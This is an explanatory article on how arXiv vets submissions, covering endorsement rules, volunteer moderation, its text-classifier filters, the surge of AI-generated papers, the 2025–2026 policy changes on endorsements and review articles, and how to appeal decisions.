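# How arXiv screens papers: endorsement, moderation and the rules for AI submissions

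## What arXiv is and who checks its papers

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online archive of preprints: research papers that their authors make public before peer review, or without it. It covers physics, mathematics, computer science and five smaller subject areas. On 12 March 2026 it held 2,983,243 articles by its own count, in *Monthly Submissions*, and it passed three million soon after. Anyone can read it. Getting a paper onto it takes more. A new submitter needs an endorsement, which is an established arXiv author's confirmation that the newcomer may post in a subject area, and the paper then has to get past software, paid staff and volunteer moderators.

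arXiv grew out of the practice of sharing unpublished physics papers by post. In the 1980s, major physics institutes mailed out each week's papers, but only to their friends, because of the cost of postage. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, recalled in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that people fought over the copies. In August 1991, the physicist Paul Ginsparg, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, spent a couple of afternoons writing software that let a small group exchange drafts by automated email. In *Preprint Déjà Vu*, Ginsparg (2017) wrote that he had expected about a hundred articles a year and had intended the system as a stopgap for about three months. Cornell University later took over arXiv and ran it until 1 July 2026, when it became an independent nonprofit with its own board of directors. infoDOCKET (2026) reported the appointment of its first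 chief executive, Penelope Lewis, at the end of that month.

Some papers are published only as preprints. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which won him a Fields Medal, appeared in 2003 only on arXiv. More often, authors also send their paper to a journal or conference. According to Ginsparg, arXiv gives them immediate visibility and a date-stamped claim to have been first, which other researchers accept. He also noticed that fields tend to adopt arXiv when progress suddenly speeds up, and that none had later abandoned it. AI fits this pattern rather well. Most research on machine learning and much research on AI safety now appears on arXiv first, because the field changes from month to month and a paper that waits for peer review may be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

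arXiv sorts papers into categories, 153 of them at the time of its *Annual Report 2023*. The ones that matter most here are cs.AI (artificial intelligence) and cs.LG (machine learning). Each paper has one main category and may also have cross-lists, which are listings in further categories. In *Authors and titles for September 2025*, the computer science listing for that month, there is a paper on stabilising unicycles whose main category belongs to mathematics. It is there because it has a second listing under systems and control. Researchers follow their fields through arXiv's regular mailings, so a cross-list puts a paper in front of a second audience.

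"AI submissions" can mean papers about AI or papers written with AI, and many papers are both. A chatbot-drafted paper on black holes fits only the second meaning. arXiv's category totals count papers by subject, so a jump in cs.AI is a jump in papers about AI. Readers can't tell from the total alone how many of those papers a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) wrote.

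### From upload to posting

When a submitter with the right endorsement uploads a paper, their account page shows it as "processing" while arXiv analyses the files. Software runs its checks, and editorial staff deal with technical faults such as broken references or a PDF whose text a machine cannot read. The paper also goes on the list that its category's moderators look through each day. If nobody objects, its status is "submitted", which *Submission Status* defines as being in the queue for announcement. Otherwise, it is "on hold" for further checks.

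According to *Availability of submissions*, the daily cutoff is 14:00 US Eastern time and the announcement follows only six hours later, at 20:00. A paper submitted on Thursday morning can therefore be public that evening, while one that arrives an hour after Friday's cutoff waits until Monday night.

arXiv posts submissions by default. In *Volunteer Moderators*, it tells prospective recruits that a moderator who finds a submission acceptable "does nothing", and the paper goes up. Moderators act only when they see a problem with the category or with the scholarly nature of the content. arXiv estimates that this takes about 10 minutes for 10 papers on a typical day. In *Automating the Horae* (2016), a study based on interviews with Ginsparg and five physics moderators, the sociologist Luis Reyes-Galindo called this "negative moderation", meaning that arXiv publishes a paper with or without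 a moderator's approval unless something flags it. Readers therefore can't tell from a posted paper whether a moderator read the abstract and found it acceptable or nobody got to it that day.

At a minute per paper, arXiv's moderators usually judge by title and abstract, and they give no feedback. This is not peer review, in which journal referees read a manuscript closely and tell the author what is wrong with it. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that an established author's next paper usually passes unless something raises a concern, that new authors get a closer look, and that the moderator often knows the people involved. Ginsparg has never claimed that this screening is enough. He wrote that if preprints had come first, scientists would still have had to invent something like journals.

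How much readers lose by this is less clear. Sigurðsson pointed to several studies in which most papers changed little during peer review, but he added that a change as small as inserting the word "no" can reverse a paper's meaning.

Submitters notice arXiv's screening most when a paper is put on hold. A moderator may think the paper belongs in another category or falls outside arXiv's scope, or may have found something odd that needs checking. Staff write to submitters about technical faults but mostly don't about moderation holds. arXiv's support page, *Why is my submission on Hold?*, attributes the lack of regular status updates to the volume of mail and invites submitters to get in touch after 48 hours. That explanation is believable given the numbers below, but a researcher with a held paper still can't tell whether the problem is a missing bibliography or a moderator's doubts about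 the whole paper.

### What the software checks

The most detailed accounts of arXiv's software come from its founder, Paul Ginsparg, and are about ten years old. He described a program that compared each day's 500 to 1,000 new papers with the existing archive and found any shared sequence of seven or more words. Other checks caught missing text, missing references and author names that did not match. The software could flag a submission and hold it for a person to review, but it did not reject papers by itself.

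The more interesting part is a text classifier, which Ginsparg explained to Reyes-Galindo. It began as a filing aid. The program ignores the few hundred commonest words and looks at technical ones such as "superconductivity" or "databases". The method is naive Bayes, which in its textbook form works like this. From past papers the program learns how often each word w occurs in each category c. For a new paper it computes, for every category,

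log P(c) + Σ log P(w | c)

where P(c) is the share of past papers in that category, P(w | c) is the frequency of the word there, and the sum runs over the paper's technical words. The category with the highest total is the best guess. "Naive" refers to the assumption that words turn up independently of one another. They don't ("black" and "hole" keep company), but the method can often rank categories well anyway.

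Moderators liked the classifier's scores, mainly because they showed where a misplaced paper might belong. Ginsparg then noticed that the few papers the classifier could not place in any category were usually fringe science, which meant it was detecting something like quality as well as subject.

Ginsparg got a similar result from the words that the first filter removed. The most common words in a language ("the", "of", "and") carry almost no content, but their frequencies differ a little between fields and between native languages. He reduced those frequencies to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. Physics papers clustered in one region and computer science papers in another. Papers by people without the usual training often fell outside both, a result he called "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering".

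Reyes-Galindo was uneasy about this, with some reason. A filter tuned to how insiders write will stop outsiders who have something to say but write in an unusual way. Filters and moderators can also reinforce each other's judgements, since arXiv updated the filters partly from moderators' decisions and moderators saw the filters' scores when deciding. The moderators he interviewed disputed that the scores strongly shaped their judgement, and he did not test whether they were right. In arXiv's defence, a flag led only to human review, and moderators were told to accept papers when in doubt. Ginsparg also cited a 2016 survey of close to 40,000 arXiv users, who agreed that quality checks of this sort were important, though such a survey largely reaches people whose papers passed the checks.

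LLMs have since made the signs that this screening relied on less reliable. Ginsparg told Ranjit Singh (2025), an ethnographer who studies AI in scientific work, that an experienced moderator could once spot a hopeless paper at a glance because its author plainly did not know the field's literature or methods. An LLM supplies the right vocabulary and a plausible abstract, so the missing steps show only when someone follows the argument, which a one-minute check does not include. Ginsparg was by then prototyping new detectors that looked at text density, stop-word patterns, slide-like bullet points and traces of machine translation. He meant them to pick out papers for closer human review. A detector that flagged any AI use would also catch researchers who use a chatbot only to tidy their English.

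### The people

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with a terminal degree, the highest in their field and usually a doctorate. Several share each category and trade days. arXiv publishes their names by discipline, so anyone can find out who moderates computer science, but the list does not show who handles cs.AI. It also forbids submitters to contact moderators directly about a paper. arXiv's reasoning is that moderators owe submissions the same confidentiality as journal referees do. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, although a journal's author normally gets the referees' comments.

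In 2023 arXiv had 21 employees. Its editorial and user support team had five staff members and several part-time students, who worked with the scientific director. On each announcement day that year, they handled between 690 and 1,035 new papers, plus hundreds of revisions and cross-lists.

Eight section editorial committees, one for each discipline, sit above the moderators and approve them jointly with the staff. A section chair heads each committee, and the chairs together make up the Editorial Advisory Council. UKSG, an association for people in scholarly publishing and libraries, reported at the time that the council was formed in a reorganisation in July 2023 and acts as arXiv's editorial board. Ralph Wijers chaired it until his death in July 2026. By October its chair was Thomas Dietterich, a professor emeritus at Oregon State University. Two other councils advise on scientific standards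 and on relations with member institutions. *Who We Are* has placed the board of directors at the top since arXiv became independent, with the chief executive running arXiv day to day.

### The load

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, a record. Kat Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, published those counts when arXiv capped how many papers each person may submit in a month. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Most of the recent growth came in the last twelve months, if Singh's figure of about 26,000 for September 2025 is right.

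Support work has grown even faster than submissions. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 per hundred submissions. In October 2023, the busiest month up to then, the rate was about 15 per hundred. arXiv may have counted tickets slightly differently in the two months, but an increase is to be expected if more of the papers are troublesome.

Submissions have grown sixfold since 2024 in cs.AI alone, not in computer science as a whole. Gault (2026), for the news site 404 Media, made a widely repeated error in reporting that they had "sextupled in the computer science category". 闻乐 (2026), covering the same announcement for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gave the figure for cs.AI and said that other categories had roughly doubled. The critic Prachee Avasthi (2026) also gave it for cs.AI. arXiv's totals also suggest that computer science did not grow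 sixfold. Monthly submissions across arXiv rose by 19,794 between the two Septembers, so if no other field shrank, computer science would have had to start below 4,000 papers a month to grow that much. A year later its listing had 14,257 entries, including cross-lists.

The *Annual Report 2023* counted 205 volunteer moderators and 208,493 new submissions for the year, or about 85 submissions per moderator per month. Divided among the same 205 people, the submissions of September 2026 come to about 197 each. That figure is a rough estimate at best, because any moderators who have joined since 2023 would lower it.

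At a minute each, the average of 197 papers a month would take a moderator a little over three hours. But one physics moderator told Reyes-Galindo of spending two or three hours on certain doubtful papers, and two of those in a month would take longer than all the one-minute checks combined. The work must also be uneven across categories, since cs.AI grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories roughly doubled. arXiv had already found by 2023 that more papers per moderator meant more holds and longer ones. In October 2026, Dietterich told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending in large numbers of low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

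## Endorsement: who may submit

A person needs an endorsement before submitting to an arXiv subject area for the first time. Moderators see the paper only after it has been uploaded. arXiv introduced the endorsement requirement on 17 January 2004, having previously relied largely on reputation. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv's early users were professional researchers and that anyone who kept posting bad papers became known for it. Reputation is a weaker check on submitters whom nobody in the field has heard of.

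arXiv wants endorsement to confirm that its contributors belong to the scientific community, at a much lower cost than peer review. It is cheap because the endorsers are unpaid and because a submitter needs only one endorsement per subject area, however many papers follow. It gives permission to submit and nothing more. Moderators can still decline the paper or move it.

### Finding an endorser

arXiv's clearest instructions are in *Math Endorsement*, its help page for mathematicians, and the procedure in other fields is much the same. The newcomer starts a submission and picks a category. arXiv then emails them a request to pass on, with a link and a six-character code. To find someone to send it to, the newcomer looks up arXiv papers that their own paper cites and clicks "Which of these authors are endorsers?" at the bottom of the abstract page. An email address is on the same page, under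 the submission history. The newcomer writes to that person, perhaps attaching a draft, and the endorser enters the code and votes.

A newcomer needs only one positive vote to be endorsed in an endorsement domain, the subject area in which an endorsement is valid. Endorsers can also vote against a newcomer. arXiv records negative votes but does not tell anyone, including the newcomer, how an endorser voted, although a newcomer who asked only one endorser can probably guess. Under an older version of the rules, positive votes had to outnumber negative ones, so one negative vote could cancel a positive one. In its later instructions, arXiv omits this condition and tells newcomers not to email large numbers of endorsers at once or ask the same one repeatedly.

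According to *How do I become an endorser?*, arXiv's software automatically gives endorser status, without an application, to any author with enough recent papers, typically two to five, first posted between three months and five years ago. The author must be registered as an author of those papers and must also be endorsed in the area. Academic standing doesn't count, so a famous professor who never posts on arXiv can't endorse anyone, though a doctoral student with a few papers there may be able to. The three-month wait protects new authors from immediate requests, and the five-year limit removes people who have stopped using arXiv. Endorsers can opt out.

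Finding the right endorser in computer science takes some care. Most of arXiv's top-level subject areas are single endorsement domains, and computer science appears to be one of them. Ousley, in *Public ML Community Post*, an appeal for an endorser on the forum of the AI platform Hugging Face, gave the threshold for endorsers as three papers in any computer science category. But arXiv's lookup shows endorsers' rights category by category. One network researcher's entry lists three computer science categories, but not cs.LG or cs.AI. This is probably because endorsers need to have been endorsed in a category themselves, even if they have posted many papers in related ones. Papers on computer vision can therefore help someone qualify as an endorser for cs.LG, but a newcomer should check that cs.LG is on the person's list before contacting them.

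arXiv does not expect endorsers to read the paper in detail or verify the results. They should know the person or see the paper, and check that the paper suits the subject area. They should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field or if the work has no connection with current research. They should also endorse only people who are submitting their own work, and keep any draft confidential.

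### The change of January 2026

Until recently, most academics did not have to seek an endorsement, because an email address at a known university or research institute usually brought one automatically. arXiv ended that arrangement in mathematics on 10 December 2025 and in all other fields on 21 January 2026. Automatic endorsement now requires both an institutional address and earlier authorship in the same field. In mathematics, the author must have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, which means registering with arXiv as one of its authors. Newcomers who don't meet both conditions need a personal endorsement. Jones (2026) reported in *Science* that people who had already posted in the same section of arXiv did not need a new endorsement. In April 2026, arXiv's general instructions still described the old arrangement.

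Ralph Wijers, who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the change was a response to a rising number of fraudulent submissions, a large fraction of them AI-generated. He said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish, according to the *Science* report carried by Library Learning Space (2026).

The people newly affected all have institutional addresses, and many of them must be students. Independent researchers already needed a personal endorsement before the January 2026 change, and they still do. If the change made things worse for them, it did so indirectly, by making them compete with students for endorsers' attention.

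### Two first papers

Suppose two people have each written a first paper on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and want to post it in cs.LG. One works alone and has a Gmail address. The other is a doctoral student whose supervisor posts in cs.LG several times a year.

If the supervisor is a co-author, it is easiest for the supervisor to upload the paper, because only the submitter needs an endorsement. The student can then claim the paper and, with a university address, should get an automatic endorsement for the next one. If the student is the sole author, they can forward the endorsement code to the supervisor, who already knows them and their work and can vote in a minute. Before January 2026, the student would not have needed the supervisor's vote.

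The independent researcher gets the same kind of code but has nobody obvious to send it to. They go through their bibliography for recent arXiv papers, check which authors can endorse for cs.LG, and write to one or two of them with the draft attached. The recipient has to open a stranger's PDF and decide whether it is serious work, has nothing to gain from doing so, and may not reply. If one agrees to endorse, the researcher can submit to cs.LG from then on, on the same terms as the student.

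The two papers could be equally good, and the student's would still probably appear first.

### Complaints from both ends

People have objected to the endorsement requirement almost since it began. In a 2005 physics paper, *Comment on Phys. Rev. D 60 084017 "Classical self-force" by F. Rohrlich*, a retired researcher whom arXiv had exempted from the requirement doubted that they could have found an endorser for the paper and said they probably wouldn't have tried. They expected the system to keep out useful work along with the crackpots, because it isn't always easy to tell a crackpot from someone "brilliant but inarticulate".

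More recently, an independent researcher complained to arXiv's support staff on 11 January 2026 and published the exchange that April as an *Open Letter* (2026). The researcher argued that the endorsement requirement puts some groups at a structural disadvantage, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. By the researcher's account, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions", said it kept no list of endorsers beyond what its site shows, and closed the ticket. The letter argues that this breached Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, a US law against disability discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, as Cornell did. No court or agency is on record as having accepted that argument. The exchange ended five days before the January change, so the complaint is about the older requirement.

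The researcher's letter made a practical proposal that deserves more attention than it seems to have got: arXiv could accept an unendorsed paper provisionally, or freeze it, while its own reviewers decide. This would help people with good work and no contacts. But it would also move the checking from thousands of endorsers to staff and moderators who already have too much to read, and anyone with a chatbot could add to their workload. A provisional route limited to a few papers a month might be manageable, but arXiv would then have to choose which papers to consider.

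Without such a route, people ask in public. Ousley's forum post offered to review work in return for an endorsement and promised that endorsing took less than a minute. In February 2026, Østerbye (2026) sent an endorsement link to a mailing list for users of the programming language Pharo. He attached his paper, recommended page 5, and explained that he wanted a place for write-ups of experiments at "workspace level". Both were open about their requests, and a mailing list of people who share a technical interest is a reasonable place to look. But arXiv asks newcomers not to email many endorsers at once, and a public request has the same effect. It is also more likely to be granted by a careless endorser than by a careful one.

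Endorsers also complain that too many people write to them. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus gets many requests, and generative AI has increased the number, so he has published a protocol. Applicants must send a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity and a complete draft. He skims the draft, then runs it through an AI review for soundness, clarity and fit with the subject area. He endorses only if all three steps succeed.

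This is a sensible way to deal with a full inbox, and it is fairer than ignoring strangers, but it is stricter than arXiv requires. A researcher without a LinkedIn account fails at the first step, and the review covers scientific soundness, which arXiv explicitly excludes from an endorser's duties. An AI reviewer may also be a poor judge of AI-written papers. Other endorsers can set different conditions or none, so an applicant's chances depend partly on whom they ask.

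### What a voucher can detect

arXiv's general answer to people who can't find an endorser is that its system may be imperfect and that they can still post on their own websites or submit to a journal. That is true, but a personal website does not put a paper in arXiv's daily mailings, and a journal can take months.

A better defence of endorsement is that it lets outsiders in. Reyes-Galindo described it as a way to admit people with few links to mainstream physics, at a time when submissions from recognised institutions got much less scrutiny or none. If arXiv had relied on institutional addresses alone, independent researchers could not have submitted at all. PhilSci-Archive, a preprint archive for the philosophy of science, still exempts current and former faculty, postdocs and graduate students from endorsement, along with earlier contributors. Doctoral students therefore keep an exemption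 there that arXiv has withdrawn, but independent newcomers need an endorser at both archives.

A university email address shows only that a university gave somebody an account. Even a first-year law student has one, so it is no evidence that the person knows any machine learning, and nobody looks at the paper before granting the endorsement. A supervisor can tell whether a student did the work and could explain it, which is hard to judge from the text alone. So a personal endorsement is a real improvement for the students Wijers had in mind, at least if the supervisor is honest, though supervisors have some reason not to be because they like their students to have papers.

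Endorsement is a much weaker check when the endorser doesn't know the author. An endorser who skims a stranger's draft can judge it little better than a moderator who has only a minute to read it. The endorser also risks little by saying yes, because votes are private and readers never learn who endorsed whom. arXiv can suspend careless endorsers, but only if it notices them. The check is therefore weakest for independent researchers, who also have the most trouble getting endorsed.

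### Whom the new rule stopped

The best evidence on the January change comes from Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, which used the records of three million arXiv papers to count first-time submitters in each category, week by week, from July 2024 to mid-April 2026. The main model is

ln E[Y] = β · Post + α + λ + ln(Total)

where Y is the number of first-time submitters in a category in a given week, Post is 1 once the new rule applies there and 0 before, α is the category's usual level, λ is an adjustment for the calendar month, and Total is all submissions to the category that week. Wang estimated β at −0.142, which means about 13 percent fewer newcomers than the volume of submissions would otherwise predict. Other versions of the model gave falls of between 11 and 18 percent. In computer science the fall was 21 percent.

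These estimates adjust for each month separately, so they depend mainly on a few weeks around the two starting dates. Two other checks make them more believable. Daily counts in computer science dropped suddenly by 20 percent on 21 January, and a week-by-week comparison outside mathematics shows newcomers staying below their earlier level until the data end, twelve weeks later. The new rule very probably kept people out, or at least delayed them.

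Wang's explanation is less convincing. Wang suggests that the rule hit hardest in fields where researchers have few co-authors and so know few possible endorsers. Economics fits, with an average of 2.8 co-authors per researcher and a fall of 49 percent. But mathematicians average only 2.4, and their fall was about 6 percent, too small to distinguish from zero in the same analysis. Quantitative biology has almost the same average as computer science but lost more than twice the share of newcomers that computer science did. A simpler possibility is that mathematicians have used arXiv for decades, so most departments have somebody who can endorse, while many economists and biologists post elsewhere.

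Wang also suggests that the missing biologists moved to bioRxiv, a separate preprint server for biology. Some may have, but arXiv lost about two first-time submitters a day in quantitative biology, while bioRxiv gained about 24 papers a day, so most of bioRxiv's growth must have had another cause.

None of these counts measure quality. Wang concludes that the burden fell on legitimate scholars rather than spammers, but the missing 21 percent in computer science could equally have come from the people Wijers wanted to discourage. It probably came from both. The people wrongly stopped would include students whose supervisors don't use arXiv, researchers changing fields, and anyone too shy to write to a stranger. To find out how many there were, someone would have to trace the missing papers and read them.

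The effect on moderators' workload is easier to estimate. Wang's data show about one first-time submitter for every five submissions. A 13 percent cut in first-time submitters therefore removes less than 3 percent of all submissions, and arXiv's recent growth would offset that in a month or two. Boboris reported in October 2026 that submissions per author were rising sharply, and endorsement does not slow authors who already have it.

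## What moderators accept, move and decline, and how to appeal

A moderator can object to any paper, however many its author has already posted. arXiv's policy requires papers to meet "scholarly standards" of form, which include carefully prepared sections, figures and references, professional language and a reasonably neutral tone. The content must also be of "scholarly interest", and moderators may decline a paper that lacks originality, novelty or significance, or that contains plagiarised or falsified material. They may also decline course projects, research proposals, news, and work that still needs major revision. Publication in a journal can help, but it doesn't guarantee that arXiv will accept a paper.

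The test of scholarly interest leaves a lot to the individual moderator's judgment. In *Moderating principles* (2022), the longtime moderator of cs.CL (computation and language, where much research on LLMs appears) applied a looser standard than arXiv's wording suggests. This moderator did not require a result to be novel, interesting "or even correct", because judging those things is a reviewer's job. Papers that ask a specific question and answer it were acceptable, as were systematic surveys of other papers and descriptions of new datasets that readers can get. The moderator did not accept papers whose whole message was "I did a thing" or two-page ideas without results. Coursework could pass if the student had written it up as a scholarly article. Another computer science moderator told AIhub (2020) that a paper needs a scientific claim, some evidence for it, and citations.

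By these accounts, moderators would decline a paper that only describes a new chatbot for tax questions. They would probably accept it if the developer also compared the chatbot's answers with an older system's, even if the new chatbot did worse. Under the written policy, a moderator could still decline the paper as insignificant. Both accounts are several years old, and moderators may have become stricter as submissions increased.

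### Moving a paper

Moderators can also reclassify a paper (move it to another category) and add or remove cross-lists. For example, under the cs.CL moderator's criteria, a paper that uses a standard language model to mark student essays contributes to education, so it belongs in an education archive rather than in computer science. If the paper instead examined how automated marking changes schools, a moderator might move it to cs.CY (computers and society) and leave a cross-list in cs.CL. The cs.CL moderator was generous with cross-lists, reasoning that subscribers lose more by missing a relevant paper than by seeing an irrelevant one.

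The author loses little if the paper is cross-listed to cs.CL, but otherwise language researchers who rely on the cs.CL mailing won't see it unless they search for it. A wrong category is also hard to fix after posting. According to *Appealing a moderation decision*, arXiv does not announce a reclassified paper in its new category if the paper is already public, so an author who wins an appeal at that stage still misses the readers who rely on that category's mailing.

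A move to one of the general categories can also hurt an author's reputation. The astrophysicist Phillip Helbig (2022) submitted a paper on cosmology to the astrophysics section, and arXiv moved it to general physics. The paper appeared in *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, a leading journal in the field, but arXiv did not move it back. The mathematician John Baez, who published Helbig's account on a blog, described general physics as the place where arXiv usually puts bad papers. Helbig thought a listing there could be worse than no listing at all, and kept the paper off arXiv.

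### Review articles and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced a stricter practice in *Attention Authors* (2025) for computer science review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. arXiv now considers these papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, and the submitter must supply proof. Ordinary research papers, which report new results, can still be posted before peer review. 404 Media corrected a story that suggested otherwise.

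arXiv's reason was that it was getting hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. An LLM can produce one of those in minutes. Ginsparg told Singh that some authors were padding their CVs with surveys that had no content, or citing one another in loops to raise their citation counts. With the new rule, a moderator can check for proof of acceptance instead of working out whether a long survey has anything to say.

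arXiv also said that it was enforcing an old policy, since it had never listed either type among the content it accepts. That may be right on paper, but the cs.CL moderator had treated surveys as one of the normal kinds of scholarly article. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, reasonably call the rule a change in practice whatever its formal status.

Elazar and Antoniak also tested whether the rule targets the right papers. They used an LLM to sort posted papers by title and abstract into reviews and other papers, counting position papers as reviews. They then ran two detectors of AI-written text. One detector, Pangram, flagged 43 percent of computer science reviews from 2025 and 23 percent of the other papers. But because there were far more of the other papers, they made up most of the AI-written ones, with an estimated 26,800 compared with 4,800 reviews. Elazar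 and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

Their data don't fully support that. A detector finds AI text, but that may be only a polished abstract on an honest paper. When they ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58 percent of them. They could study only posted papers, because arXiv did not give them data on declined ones, so the worst reviews are probably missing. A review may also take a moderator much longer to judge than a paper with an experiment. Still, they estimate that about 12,000 of the 153,000 computer science papers in 2025, or 8 percent, were reviews. Unless reviews do take much longer to judge, the rule saves a modest amount of time.

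The rule affects some fields far more than others. Elazar and Antoniak classed 49 percent of papers in computers and society as reviews or position papers, compared with 16 percent in artificial intelligence, 6 percent in machine learning and 2 percent in computer vision. The rule will keep less than 49 percent of computers and society papers off arXiv, because some will pass peer review and be posted later, and the news site The Decoder reported that arXiv makes an exception for research on the social impact of technology. A study of how chatbots change hiring should therefore be exempt. An essay arguing that governments should license large AI models is harder to classify, because it is about social impact but is also clearly a position paper.

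AI safety researchers have more reason to worry about arXiv's peer review requirement than most computer scientists, because they often make their arguments in position papers. Someone who argues that developers should keep a model's written reasoning readable to humans may have good reasons but no experiment to report. The paper now needs peer review before it can go on arXiv, and suitable reviewers are hard to find. *An Alignment Journal*, a plan for a journal on AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), says that established venues often don't support work that goes beyond conventional computer science. It says workshops are more open, but they filter poorly for quality and don't provide formal publications.

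Authors can still publish such papers on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for this research, where specialists will find them but other machine learning researchers probably won't. A delay of some months also matters more for an argument about next year's AI systems than for a survey of image compression. Some authors will presumably add a small experiment and submit the result as a research paper, which adds to moderators' reading without giving readers much of value.

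Some universities can host the reviews and position papers that arXiv won't take. Stanford Digital Repository now invites the university's computer scientists to deposit theirs, and gives each paper a permanent identifier. Authors without a university have to find another host.

### Rejections and delays

Ginsparg showed Singh a graph of arXiv's rejection rate, which had been low and stable for years and rose sharply from 2023, when LLMs came into wide use. He said most of the surge came from new submitters, not from established authors who had started submitting rubbish. Nature reported that arXiv used to reject 2 to 3 percent of submissions and was rejecting about 10 percent by late 2025.

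arXiv did not blame AI for all of these rejections. According to infoDOCKET's *AI Content Is Tainting Preprints* (2025), arXiv estimated that August that it rejected roughly 2 percent of submissions as products of AI, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), or both. Moderators may have missed AI text in other papers that they declined for being bad. The new rule on reviews will also have pushed the rate up from November 2025, though the rise began well before it.

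There is no percentage for 2026, but CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that rejection rates had climbed and that the number of papers held for review had climbed faster. arXiv eventually rejects many of the held papers too.

Most accepted papers still appeared quickly, at least until the summer. In July 2026, a submitter annoyed by a hold published an analysis of posting delays since 2015, comparing the submission and announcement dates of 63,847 papers. The dates came from announcement pages saved by the Internet Archive, sampled about every three months, and from arXiv's own pages for the latest 90 days. Delays showed no sustained increase over the period. In cs.AI, the median paper appeared after one working day and 90 percent appeared within two. In cs.CY, the held paper's category, the median was two days, but one paper in ten took 21 days or more.

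The submitter guessed that many cs.CY papers were first submitted to the wrong category. Moderators may also take longer to decide whether a paper on AI policy is research or opinion. Whatever the reason, people who write about AI governance can expect a longer wait than people who train models.

The analysis is seriously limited because it counts only papers that arXiv eventually posted. It leaves out papers that moderators declined, even after a two-month wait, and papers still on hold when the data ended. Holds could therefore have become longer and more common, as CERN Courier's report suggests, without much effect on these figures. The analysis also ended before the record submissions of September 2026. In October, nearly 4,000 papers were waiting to go public, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which was summarising a report in Nature. Moderators were handling about 1,000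 papers a day, so clearing those papers would take about four days if no new ones arrived.

### How to appeal

An author can appeal through arXiv's user support portal if arXiv declines a paper or puts it in the wrong category. The appeal should give the paper's identifier and any earlier correspondence, describe the research in detail, and explain how the content fits the requested category. For a declined paper, the author also attaches the PDF. Only authors can appeal a decline.

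Staff acknowledge the appeal with a ticket number and pass it to an appellate moderator, who reconsiders the original decision. Most appeals take up to two weeks, and arXiv asks authors to wait four weeks before inquiring. If the appeal succeeds, the appellate moderator may still ask for changes. In some cases, arXiv won't consider an appeal until a conventional journal has accepted the paper.

If the appeal fails, the author gets the decision without detailed feedback and cannot appeal again. In unusual cases, the author can open another ticket and ask for the section chair, who will check whether arXiv followed its procedure but is very unlikely to overrule a moderator on content. Asking for the chair is therefore worthwhile if a paper sat untouched for two months, but usually not if the author thinks the moderator misunderstood a theorem.

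Authors may have to answer an objection they have never seen. arXiv won't consider repeated requests that contain nothing new, so an appeal should add something, such as a journal's acceptance letter or a clearer account of what the paper found. Since October 2026, a mistaken decline also hurts authors more because, as Avasthi pointed out, a rejected paper counts toward the submitter's limit of two a month.

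Helbig's appeal took more than four months. By his account, arXiv gave him a reason for the move only after three months, when a well-known cosmologist threatened to complain to arXiv's sponsors, and he doubted that it was the real reason. The chair of the physics committee replied that he could not investigate disputes over individual papers. Helbig wanted an outside body, such as the International Astronomical Union, to make the final decision, and wanted arXiv to accept papers from major journals automatically. arXiv has since begun requiring computer science reviews to have a journal's or conference's approval, but that approval does not guarantee that arXiv will accept them.

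### Decisions without reasons

Complaints about unexplained decisions are much older than LLMs. In *Thought police* (2015), the physicist Nicolas Gisin described how arXiv handled a paper by two of his doctoral students, which argued that nobody can fall into a black hole. arXiv kept it on hold for months, then told the students that moderators had found it "inappropriate for arXiv". Gisin could not match the decision to any of the five grounds for rejection arXiv then listed. He thought the paper was probably wrong, but neither he nor the colleagues he asked could find the mistake, and a physics journal published it after the students did a further calculation. arXiv immediately rejected the students' second paper, which was uncontroversial.

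Gisin concluded that the students were on a blacklist. Physics Today (2016) reported that other scientists took up his call for more transparency. In its present policy, arXiv warns anyone with a declined paper to expect closer scrutiny next time, which is a milder possible explanation. A student whose first decline was a mistake may not see a clear difference between that scrutiny and a blacklist.

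More recent rejections come with a reason, though a general one. In February 2025, arXiv turned down a paper by the mathematician Jesús Guillera, who already had forty articles there, because it "does not contain sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". His colleague Doron Zeilberger (2025), in *Opinion 191*, called the paper a masterpiece and compared moderators to nightclub bouncers. Within a month, arXiv had agreed to post an expanded version. The cognitive scientist Ulrike Hahn, in *Is AI killing scientific reform?* (2026), quoted the same phrase from the email rejecting her own submission. She objected that other researchers are meant to judge originality and substance once a preprint is public.

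Authors can learn from the phrase that their paper failed on content rather than form. Gisin's students learned less than that. But authors still don't know whether the moderator found the result trivial, thought it was already known, or suspected that they had used a chatbot. Guillera's case suggests that a longer paper sometimes solves the problem, but an author would have to guess that.

These cases can't show how often moderators make mistakes. They come from people with a reputation or a well-known friend, who complained in public, and arXiv's side is mostly missing. Authors whose papers deserved rejection have little reason to write about it, and unknown authors with good papers may not be heard. Measuring the error rate would require experts to review a random sample of declined papers. Outsiders can't do this because of the refusal that Elazar and Antoniak met, but arXiv could do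 it privately and publish only the totals.

arXiv's case for silence rests partly on its moderators' duty of confidentiality. Public discussion of a declined paper could embarrass its author. Sigurðsson told people who asked about Helbig's paper that arXiv does not discuss individual decisions with third parties. He added that disappointed authors sue, so arXiv follows its lawyers' advice. These are good reasons not to explain a decision to the public. They are weaker reasons not to explain it to the author, who has already read the paper, although a detailed explanation would give a litigious author more to argue with.

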